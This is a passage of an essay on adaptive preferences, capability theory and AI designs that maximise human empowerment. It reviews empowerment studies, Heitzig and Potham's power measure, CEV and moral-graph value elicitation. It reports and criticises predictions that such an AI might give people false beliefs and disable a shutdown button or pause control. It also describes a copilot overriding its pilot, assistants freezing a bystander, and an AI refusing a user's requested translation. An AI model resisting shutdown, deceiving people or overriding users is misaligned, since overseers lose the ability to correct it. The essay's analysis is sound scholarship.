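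Adaptation can also distort measures of freedom. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If we measure his freedom by whether his options include his favourite, he lost freedom when the ban began and regained it when his preference changed. A government could then make its citizens freer just by waiting for them to stop wanting what it had banned.

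Some economists have proposed using the preferences Bob could reasonably have instead of the ones he has. Costella objects that people disagree about which preferences are reasonable, and that working them out from Bob's deeper values takes information that even Bob may lack. She proposes looking at how options contribute to self-expression. Bob expresses more of himself by choosing to farm if he could have been a doctor and turned it down, so medicine can still matter to his freedom after he has stopped wanting it. The fasting woman's food matters in the same way. Costella's proposal explains why the ban harms Bob, but it doesn't measure how much he would now gain from a medical school compared with, say, a better tractor.

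Extrapolation may help with that, depending on what has adapted. Suppose two women each report only a slight wish to go to school. The strength of each wish is how much the woman values school multiplied by her estimate of her chance of going. Asha values school at 10 and thinks her chance is 0.1, while Bina values it at 2 and thinks her chance is 0.5, so both report a wish of strength 1. When both learn that their chance is really 0.9, Asha's wish rises to 9 but Bina's only to 1.8.

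The information removes the distortion in Asha's case. But if Bina values school little because she grew up being told that it was not for girls, extrapolation may preserve the distortion. She might change her mind if she could vividly imagine an educated life, as Sidgwick's definition requires, or if she wished she were more curious, as CEV allows. But her wishes about what sort of person to be may have adapted too. An AI could estimate what she would have wanted if she had grown up where girls went to school, but a woman raised there would have a different history, and Bina might not see why that woman's wishes should count as her own.

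It is also hard to say which preferences have adapted in a bad way, since nearly all preferences adapt to some extent. Rawls praises people who adjust their tastes to the income they can expect. He means people who can expect a fair share, whereas Sen worries about people who have been denied one. So we may need a view about what people are entitled to before we can call a preference distorted. Nussbaum's list supplies such a view, but a critic who rejects the list will probably also reject judgments of distortion based on it.

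Critics also call the diagnosis paternalistic. A woman who tells a visitor that she doesn't want to work outside the home may know what she is giving up. Perhaps she has decided that she would lose her family's support if she took a job, and that this support is worth more to her. A visitor who calls her preference adaptive treats a sensible decision as a sign that her circumstances have distorted her judgment. The visitor's own preferences may also have adapted, for example to a society in which people see little of their relatives.

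This is a good reason not to force functionings on people, but a weaker one against giving them capabilities. We can open a school without deciding whether Bina's lack of interest is genuine, and ask her again once she has a real chance of going. Nussbaum (2014) argues that capabilities in a society encourage people to hope and prevent "pessimistic adaptive preferences". If Bina still isn't interested, we have better evidence that she means it. Building the school is still somewhat paternalistic if the villagers wanted the money spent on an irrigation pump. Other people may also press Bina to attend, so the new option has some drawbacks for her.

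### London and Heidari's model of benefit from AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the capability approach to AI systems. They start from Sen's model of conversion but separate a person's own characteristics from the conditions of her society, so they can distinguish a broken leg from an employer's ban on using the lift. They define benefit by how an interaction changes three sets.

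- *Q* contains all the combinations of functionings open to a person.
- *Q*\* contains the combinations in *Q* that keep her above a threshold for each basic capability. They mention Nussbaum's ten as one possible list.
- *M* contains the combinations in *Q* that no other beats by her own values, where beating means doing at least as well on all her goals and better on at least one.

An interaction is permissible only if it meets two conditions. If *Q*\* contained any combinations beforehand, it must still contain at least one afterward. For everything in *M*, the interaction must also leave her something at least as good on all her goals. A system provides a weak benefit if it merely adds to *Q* in some way she likes, and a meaningful benefit only if it improves *Q*\* or *M*.

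In a hypothetical example, Greta is 82, cares about seeing friends and gardening, and is above every threshold throughout. In a town flat she would score 3 for friends and 1 for gardening, and in a cottage 1 for friends and 3 for gardening. Both homes are in *M*, since neither beats the other.

| Change | Flat (friends, gardening) | Cottage (friends, gardening) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice-controlled speaker plays music | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | Weak benefit |
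| An AI system arranges lifts to an allotment | 3, 2 | 1, 3 | Meaningful benefit |
| A monitoring system improves life in the cottage, but her family makes her give up the flat | Not available | 2, 4 | Not permissible |

The family might defend the third change by pointing out that Greta's best total has risen from 4 to 6. London and Heidari would reject this defence, because nothing she has left is as good for seeing friends as the flat was. Rejecting it protects her from other people's views about how much gardening is worth an afternoon with a friend. If Greta herself has a settled view about that, the model can use a single score for her, and the third change might be a benefit. But someone would first have to find out her view.

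The values that define *M* belong to a "well-informed, considered" life plan, and London and Heidari distinguish them from passing desires. So their model includes something close to extrapolated ends as well as a list of capabilities. Because it treats these values as fixed, it does not show whether they have adapted. If Greta has come to think that old people shouldn't expect company, losing her friends might not count as a loss in *M*. The thresholds in *Q*\*, which don't depend on her values, would still give her some protection.

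However, the thresholds depend on a person's characteristics. London and Heidari allow a lower threshold for someone whose disability is so profound that she could never reach the usual level. This is sensible, but what is possible changes with technology. If designers base a threshold on what a woman who cannot speak can do today, they may overlook a device that would let her talk to her friends.

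London and Heidari also set conditions for overriding someone's choice for her own good. They adapt an example in which a man who wants to go uptown is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows where he wants to go, the man is unaware of his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and the pull does him less harm than the wrong train would. They think all four conditions are necessary, and warn that people often misjudge one another's values. A daughter who installs a monitor because she cares about her mother's safety may not know her mother cares more about privacy.

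London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and developers, not as something to turn into code, and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries. Some machine-learning researchers have instead worked on measures of empowerment, which a computer can estimate without a list of capabilities or a life plan. London and Heidari left several problems for later work, including how to treat changes in a person's values and whose interests should come first. For products with many users, they suggest defining assistance by the users' common or average life plans. The common parts of those plans may be a good guide, but an average could be misleading. If half the users cared only about friends and half only about gardening, the average plan would give equal weight to both, even though no user does.

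## AI systems designed to increase people's power to act

An AI system that works for millions of strangers may know little about what any of them wants. Rawls's parties don't know their own aims, so they ask for all-purpose means. Some machine-learning researchers have taken a similar approach, building assistants that try to increase people's power to reach their goals without working out what those goals are.

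### Measuring power in bits

The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They defined it as the most information that someone's actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later. Let *s* be the present state, *A* her next few actions and *S*′ the state that follows them. Her empowerment is then

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = *H*(*S*′ | *s*) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*).

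*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much less uncertain we would be about the later state if we learned what she had done. To find the maximum, we consider every way she could spread her choices over the actions open to her, including ways she never would.

Suppose Mira and Tom have the same rail pass, which covers eight stations. Every train goes where it should, so once we know which train Tom took, we know where he is, and *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*) is zero. His empowerment is therefore the largest possible value of *H*(*S*′ | *s*). Our uncertainty about where he will be is greatest when he is equally likely to go to any station, which gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, when each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a person can reach. Mira uses a wheelchair and only two of the stations have lifts, so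 her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Mira and Tom hold the same pass but differ in empowerment. Empowerment is therefore closer to capability than to primary goods as a measure, although the reason for using it is closer to Rawls's. Because the measure is logarithmic, an extra option also adds more for people who have few. A lift at a third station would give Mira another 0.58 bits, while a ninth station would give Tom only 0.17.

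When outcomes are uncertain, the number of reachable states can overstate a person's empowerment. If every train went to a random station, Tom could still end up at any of the eight, but he couldn't influence which one, so his empowerment would be zero. If unreliable lifts made one in ten of Mira's journeys end at the wrong one of her two stations, *H*(*S*′ | *A*, *s*) would be 0.47 bits, and her empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.53.

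### The first assistants

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to help people whose goals the assistant did not know. In one illustration, a robot controls four doors and a person wants to go through door C. If the robot tries to infer her goal, it may guess wrongly and open door B. If it tries to increase her empowerment instead, it opens both B and C, but leaves A shut because she cannot fit through it and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

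In one simulation, an artificial person was trapped in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant considered only two squares as possible goals and one of them was correct, it always succeeded, and the person took 2.6 steps on average. When neither square was the true goal, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, and when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, it was 50 per cent. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal square, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, although the person took 4.8 steps on average. So inferring the goal works better than maximising empowerment when there are only a few possible goals and the assistant's list includes the true one.

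Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot program that could not see the landing site. Both versions of the copilot learned from a reward for successful landings, and one also received a small bonus for the player's empowerment. Players landed 33 per cent of the time with the copilot that received the bonus and 17 per cent with the other. Computing empowerment in real time would have taken too long, so the bonus was based on how widely the craft's position varied over ten random simulated flights. This is a rough substitute, because a craft in a gale might end up in many places even if the pilot had no control over it.

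When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing counted as a loss of power because a craft can go in many more directions from the air than from the ground.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaced the maximum in Klyubin's definition with "effective empowerment", the information that a person's actions carry given how she actually behaves. A program can learn this quantity from observed behaviour, which let the researchers move from small grids to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that over long enough periods, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the square of people's average reward. The proof assumes that people act roughly rationally, that every state can eventually be reached and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

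This change makes the measure less like capability. If Tom visits his sister seven days out of eight and otherwise picks one of the other seven stations at random, his effective empowerment is about 0.9 bits, although he could still reach all eight stations. If he visits her every day, his effective empowerment is zero. The rich woman who always fasts would lose no effective empowerment if her food disappeared. Under Klyubin's original definition, her empowerment would fall, because it depends on what she could do rather than what she does.

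### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often propose a long block of code that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

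The method picks a random point in each finished program and uses a language model to estimate how probable the following text is, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It multiplies these probabilities and cuts the text off before the product falls below a threshold of 2^(−η), where the researchers choose η. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.15. The running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.81, 0.32 and 0.05. If η is 0.32, the threshold is 0.80 and the assistant learns to suggest three tokens. If η is 4, the threshold is 0.06 and it learns to suggest four.

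Entropy is related to empowerment because the programmer's next token cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. If what she is about to type is easy to predict, typing it gives her little influence, and an assistant can do it for her. But entropy is only an upper limit, since the name she gives a variable may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

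Ellis and colleagues tested the assistant on 18 people in a double-blind study. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One used Empower with η at 4, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported *p*-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. More participants also found Empower's suggestions relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

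Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's. Because Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, they accepted fewer in total, roughly 17 compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. So they liked an assistant that interrupted less and guessed wrong less often. The study did not measure whether they could do more with Empower, which is what empowerment is supposed to mean.

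The researchers did measure success with simulated programmers. A larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best alternative. Some of the alternatives were trained on the same programs, but with suggestions of fixed or random length.

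| Assistant | Gemma-3-27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 24.9 | 17.4 |

Empower came first every time, though its two-point lead with Qwen3-8B is within the margin of error. The results suggest that choosing where to stop matters more than keeping suggestions short. The tests used small models and contest problems, and Ellis and colleagues say that ordinary code may need a better way to estimate what is predictable.

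Ellis and colleagues suggest in the lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work. That works when the predictable tasks are also the dull ones. But a woman who has voted for the same party for forty years is predictable, and she may still want to cast her own vote. An assistant that could predict more of what people do would also leave them less to do. Ellis and colleagues expect future assistants to take predictable actions automatically, and such assistants would need some way to tell which of those actions people want to take themselves.

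### Power as the number of goals within reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) argues that power is the ability to reach goals, which a measure of information captures only indirectly. Klyubin's definition also ignores people's mistakes and their false beliefs about one another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), which was inspired by Sen, derives a revised measure from explicit axioms. The proposed AI system needs a list of goals that people might have and a model of how people with each goal would act, but it does not form beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

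They build the measure in stages.

- *C*(*g*) is a person's chance of reaching goal *g* if she had it, reduced somewhat for delay.
- *I* = log₂ ∑ *C*(*g*)^ζ is her individual power, where the sum runs over all the possible goals. They require ζ to be greater than 1 and suggest 2.
- *P* = −log₂ ∑ 2^(−ξ*I*) is the power of everyone together, where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how much inequality matters.
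- *L* combines the values of *P* at all future times and under uncertainty. It penalises periods in which people have very little power, as well as risk.

The AI is then more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher *L*. It does not always choose the one that scores highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect any such measure to miss something important about power.

If Tom can reach each of eight goals with certainty, *I* is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, as before. Mira's unreliable lifts give her a 0.9 chance of reaching each of two goals, so with ζ at 2 her power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits. If the trains ran at random, Tom would have a one-in-eight chance of reaching each goal whatever he did, and his power would be log₂(8/64) = −3 bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret such a result to mean that nature has all the power and the person has none.

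The axioms determine the shape of these formulas. One requires that a person's power increase when some probability moves from a harder goal to an easier one, which is why ζ must be greater than 1. Another requires that power in unrelated parts of life add up. Someone who can choose between four jobs and, separately, eight towns has 32 combinations, and the logarithm gives 5 bits, which is 2 for the jobs plus 3 for the towns. Under a third, which economists also use for income, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, as long as it does not reverse their positions.

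With ξ at 1, Tom's 3 bits and Mira's 1 bit give *P* = −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68. If each had 2 bits, *P* would be 1, although the total is the same. As ξ grows, the result depends more and more on the least powerful person. The measure then works much like Rawls's difference principle, with power in place of primary goods.

Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last bit of choice. When ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for reducing the other's to zero. But this protection weakens as the population grows. If a million other people have 1 bit each, the AI could take away one person's last bit to give each of the others about 1.5 millionths of a bit more. To rule that out in a world of eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. The AI would then do almost anything for the least powerful person, and Pogge's worry about the burden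 on everyone else would return.

### What such an AI would do

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the measure in a small simulated world with one person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. Most of their other predictions come from simplified mathematical cases or informal argument.

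They predict that the AI would limit the number of options it offers. If a person chooses among *k* options and makes more mistakes as *k* grows, the best number of options is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, the best number is 19. A shop with 10 shirts would give her 2.3 bits of power, one with 19 would give her 2.4, and one with 100 only 1.5. This accounts for part of Dworkin's complaint about the effort of choosing. But if the AI decided that an elderly man was easily confused and set β at 1, it would offer him about two options, and he would find it hard to prove that it had underestimated him.

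The AI would also ask for confirmation before obeying some commands, make binding promises about how it would respond to people, and follow social norms that help people reach their goals. It would normally divide money equally, unless power rose much faster than money. It would give someone the means to harm herself only if it thought she almost certainly would not do so.

Other predictions are less welcome. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make them cooperate less. It would usually disable a button that let people destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It would usually let people pause it, unless it expected them to do so often. In one calculation, a person has 90 bits of power without the AI's help and 100 with it, and the AI keeps the pause button working only if her chance of pressing it at each opportunity is below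 about one in eleven.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power overall. This defence is weak for the pause button, because people need the button most when the AI has misjudged what increases their power, and an AI that has made this mistake would also misjudge whether to leave the button on. Heitzig and Potham do propose some remedies, such as a penalty for giving people false beliefs. They also suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start reducing people's power, which might give it a reason to keep the button working.

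### People who want fewer options

People often give up options on purpose. Someone who takes religious vows, has a child or spends her savings on a voyage may end up with fewer possible futures. Suppose a novice has eight ways of life open to her and her vows would leave only one. An AI that maximised her empowerment would try to delay her, because the vows would reduce her empowerment from 3 bits to 0 in every later year. Some new options also harm the people who receive them, as with Dworkin's bank teller.

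One reply is that many of these choices trade one kind of power for another. The voyage costs money but may bring knowledge and friends. The hovering copilot also planned only a short way ahead. Planning further ahead would have taken into account that the pilot would run out of fuel without landing, and could get out and do other things after landing. This reply works for the spacecraft and probably for most spending, but not for the vows, which the novice values partly because they are irrevocable.

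Heitzig and Potham have a better answer for someone who wants to take vows. Their measure counts a goal only if a person can reach it, so an AI that never let anyone take vows would deprive people of that goal. They therefore expect the AI to ask for confirmation and eventually obey. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and slightly prefers to reach the goal sooner. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability *C* is 0.89. Asking once for confirmation raises *C* to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it very slightly.

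That example assumes the AI counts only people's present power. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham expected a more patient AI to ask more often, because each delay keeps the person's choice open a little longer. A convent also makes novices wait, but it tells them in advance how long and isn't trying to keep them undecided.

### Options that nobody wants

When outcomes are certain, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options, so Sen's objection to counting applies to both. Suppose Mira can currently reach only one station, and the railway can afford either a lift at the hospital or four lifts at disused platforms. The hospital lift would raise her empowerment to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while the other four would raise it to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so an AI that maximised her empowerment would choose the disused platforms.

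The count also depends on how finely the designer divides up the world. If each of Tom's eight stations has four platforms and the AI treats each platform as a separate state, his empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5, although he can do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their measure has this problem, because some goals have many more variants than others. They also discuss treating every possible state as a goal. That removes the need for a separate list of goals, but the result still depends on how the AI's model divides the world into states.

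The obvious remedy is to give more weight to goals that people are more likely to have. The proof about effective empowerment also gives a reason to do this, because it assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly, when hardly anyone has a disused platform as a goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would not require data about any particular person. They also describe an AI that starts with no view about a person's goals and gradually learns them, so it ends up somewhere between empowering her and helping her get what she wants.

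This would probably get Mira to the hospital, but the AI would no longer be indifferent to ends, because it would use a rough picture of what people tend to want, much like the range of preferences that Foster uses to compare sets of options. How well it served people with rare goals would depend on whether that picture included those goals. A pilgrim whose shrine is near a disused platform might do better under simple counting.

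Even with sensible weights, a single total can hide an important loss. An AI could take away someone's vote and offset this with a wider choice of restaurants. Under London and Heidari's model, the AI could not do this if political participation is on the list of basic capabilities. Heitzig and Potham object that such a list is hard to compile and that an AI would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. Both points are fair, but their own measure doesn't protect any particular thing a person can do, even though it protects her last bit of power.

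### People the assistant isn't helping

Most of these experiments involve one person and one assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander. In its simulations, a user and a bystander move around a five-by-five grid towards changing goals, while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. One assistant maximises the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another infers the user's goal. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant body and checked how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

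| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the session. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it by accident. So the percentages include cases where the assistant failed to help as well as cases where it did harm.

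The most striking difference is in the last row. Yang and colleagues think that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander to stop him getting in the user's way. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for his movements and had less reason to stop them. Maximising the user's empowerment was therefore safer for bystanders than pursuing her goal, but it still weakened them in at least a quarter of the layouts.

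Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had weakened the bystander, this assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer of her goals as a result. They gave the two people equal weight, but say there is no ground truth about whom to favour. With many bystanders, the assistant would also have to know what each could do.

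A simple sum also permits extreme inequality. If two people have 1 bit each, an assistant could raise the sum from 2 to 4 by leaving one with 4 bits and the other with none. Heitzig and Potham's *P* with ξ at 1 would fall slightly, from 0 to −0.09, so their AI would not make this change. Their formula seems better suited to a shared world, but their simulation had only one person, so it did not test how the formula treats inequality.

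### What the designer still has to choose

The designer of an AI that ignores people's actual goals still has to make several value judgements for them. Heitzig and Potham's measure has seven adjustable numbers, which set, among other things, how much to favour the present over the future, the weak over the strong, and goals that people can reach soon. The designer must also decide which goals are possible, how finely to divide up the world and how to model human mistakes. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, and ask independent researchers to look for failures in the approach.

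They also say that a very large-scale system would have to settle who counts as human and would run into problems of population ethics. One such problem follows from their axioms, which require that adding a person with unlimited power leave *P* unchanged, so that adding anyone with less power lowers it. With ξ at 1, one person with 3 bits gives a *P* of 3, and two people with 3 bits each give a *P* of 2. An AI that compared populations of different sizes in this way would have a reason to discourage births, however much power the children would have had.

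A designer could avoid this by fixing the population in advance or by taking an average, but then she would have to decide how much the power of people who do not yet exist should count. Rawls's parties also have to consider later generations, but they can debate the principle before anyone acts on it. If a designer writes her answer into a formula, the people it affects may never learn that she made a choice.

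## Whether a lasting AI should serve common means, personal ends or both

A choice hidden in a formula does less damage if people can undo its effects. Voters can remove a government that spends money on the wrong things, and someone who dislikes an AI assistant can stop using it. Mistakes are much harder to correct if an AI system becomes powerful enough to prevent correction, or if people come to depend on it too heavily to manage without it. Yudkowsky complained that other proposals for AI morality didn't allow for the possibility that the programmers had chosen the wrong principles.

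A designer who shares this worry could have the AI promote all of people's ends, so that it neglects nothing they care about. She could instead have it secure only common means, such as rights and income, which people can still use if their ends change. Or she could have it secure common means or capabilities for everyone and help with a person's own ends only when that person asks.

A hypothetical user, Ruth, tells her AI assistant in January that she wants to learn Portuguese so that she can talk to her grandchildren's other grandmother without help. By March she is tired, and asks the assistant to translate the grandmother's messages and write the replies. If it does this every day, she will probably never learn.

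### What a short list leaves out

Yudkowsky's case for ends rests partly on his objection to short lists of principles. As a simplification, he writes human values as a sum, *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*₂₄₅(*x*), where *x* is a state of the world and each term stands for one drive in human psychology. An AI built around ten principles has only ten terms, *V*₁ to *V*₁₀, which may match the first ten drives imperfectly. It gives no weight to the other 235 drives, so it would sacrifice any amount of them for a tiny gain in its ten terms.

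How much people lose depends on how their values combine. Suppose the AI has a fixed amount of effort to divide, and each value gains the square root of the effort spent on it. If the AI divides its effort equally among *k* of *n* values, people get √(*k*/*n*) of what they could have had. A list that omits one of 11 values would therefore leave them with 95 per cent, while a list that omits 235 of 245 would leave them with 20 per cent.

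However, adding values together may be the wrong model. A long, healthy and well-fed life in a locked room does not seem 95 per cent as good as the same life with the door open. If some values multiply instead, the complete absence of one can cancel the value of the others. Yudkowsky's own example, an AI that keeps people safe by taking away their liberty, fits multiplication better than the sum he wrote down.

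A list of means can omit things too. An AI that maximised everyone's income might leave them without quiet streets or time for one another. Rawls's list is less dangerous when a government uses it, partly because governments leave most of life alone. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that optimising for almost any single measure could have bad results. As a partial remedy, he discusses "satisficing", which requires only that people have enough of certain goods. An AI that guaranteed everyone a good share of means and then stopped would leave people free to look after whatever the list had omitted. The risk of omissions is therefore a stronger objection to maximising the goods on a list than to guaranteeing people a share of them.

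Yudkowsky applied the same caution to rights. He accepted that if the extrapolated wishes of 80 per cent of humanity formed one bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. A correspondent found this disturbing, but Yudkowsky still refused to write a bill of rights into the first version of CEV. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He would not want al-Qaeda programmers in his position to build in their convictions, so he thought he should not build in his own. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", someone who could inspect the likely outcome and switch the AI off but could not steer it.

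He gave another argument for starting with a collective decision. Humanity can decide together to give each person a protected sphere, but if everyone starts with a veto over what affects them, it may never decide anything together. This is plausible because, among eight billion people, some would refuse any proposal.

Still, leaving out all ten rights to avoid three mistakes also loses the seven that would have been right, at the time when people know least about how the AI will behave. Yudkowsky's refusal makes most sense if the rights would be permanent. If people could amend them later through a demanding procedure, the three mistakes would do less harm, and the threatened 20 per cent would not have to rely only on a judge pressing a switch. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would choose a built-in bill of rights as soon as CEV gave it the chance.

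Ruth's case shows on a small scale what an AI devoted to personal ends might do. It might conclude that Ruth would prefer to learn the language if she were more patient, and so refuse to translate. If it is right, she may thank it in a year. But if her enthusiasm in January was a passing mood and she really cares about staying in touch with her family, the AI has made that harder to serve a preference she will never have.

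### Asking people for their reasons

An AI would make fewer such mistakes if it knew why people want things as well as what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons as situations arise. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a single score to their choices. These people usually judge something narrow, such as which answer follows the instructions more closely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are willing to trade price against quality, but they don't expect it to show what is good for someone across her whole life.

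*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing bare preferences with "thick models of value", which are structured descriptions that include people's reasons and the social meaning of what they do. A ranking that puts career above family looks the same whether the person is ambitious or has given in to pressure. Written principles, meanwhile, can be too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining only the ideas. The paper compares its models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone should say.

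A model of this kind might record that Ruth wants to learn Portuguese *in order to* be close to the other grandmother. The assistant could then see that translating a message serves the same purpose in the short run, and that refusing might defeat it.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried one such method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They recruited 500 Americans to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, and each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

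OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for when choosing, which the participant could edit. The card was supposed to leave out anything merely instrumental. For example, if someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, her card should include wanting a place where they can talk intimately, but not needing the restaurant to be open. Of the participants, 97 per cent arrived at a card, and after merging duplicates the researchers had 85 values.

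Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows. It contained one small loop, whose arrows the researchers ignored when they looked for the winning values.

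The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Suppose arrows lead from three values to A, and one arrow leads from A to D. Counting arrows puts A ahead of D by three to one. PageRank also passes A's support on to D, so with its usual settings D scores 0.38 and A scores 0.34. The researchers compare this to finding a candidate for an unusual job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, and then following the recommendations. The result may therefore depend heavily on a single arrow. If participants were wrong about the step from A to D, everything that supported A would wrongly count towards D.

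The method seemed to pick up relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants mentioned that they had had or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of those interviews. As more judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly when ranked by a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

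Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair. To measure fairness, they showed participants their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether theirs had ended up in a fair place. A participant could answer yes without having an opinion about most of the 100 arrows. About 70 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent gained respect for the other participants. The process took a median of 15 minutes.

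The stories are the method's weakest part. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could check this by giving a separate group equally persuasive stories in which the same people change their values in the opposite direction. If that group also saw gains in wisdom, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than the values themselves.

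Klingefjord and colleagues think CEV treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI simulates. They would rather take a snapshot of what people care about, in a form that anyone can inspect. This avoids the unfamiliar adviser that troubled Rosati, because real people judge each step. But a snapshot includes only the steps that people can already recognise as improvements. The researchers hope that a much more capable AI could add new steps for people to check. A chain of a thousand steps might then lead to values that nobody at the start could understand, even if each step had seemed wise to the people who checked it. So far they have found only that such judgements seem to chain together over about one step.

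The study also provides less evidence about personal ends than it appears to. Participants said how a chatbot should respond to anyone in a certain situation, and the graph contains nothing about the particular girl who is asking. For example, they shared a standard for helping people with ends that only those people can supply. They agreed that it is wiser to help someone put her own understanding into words than to give her a list of different viewpoints.

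In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on a larger moral graph, but did not yet know whether people would prefer to use that model. All three researchers also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which presents their study as a leading example of thick models but says the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations. Edelman and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent can reliably act on values that people have expressed in this way.

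### Keeping options open

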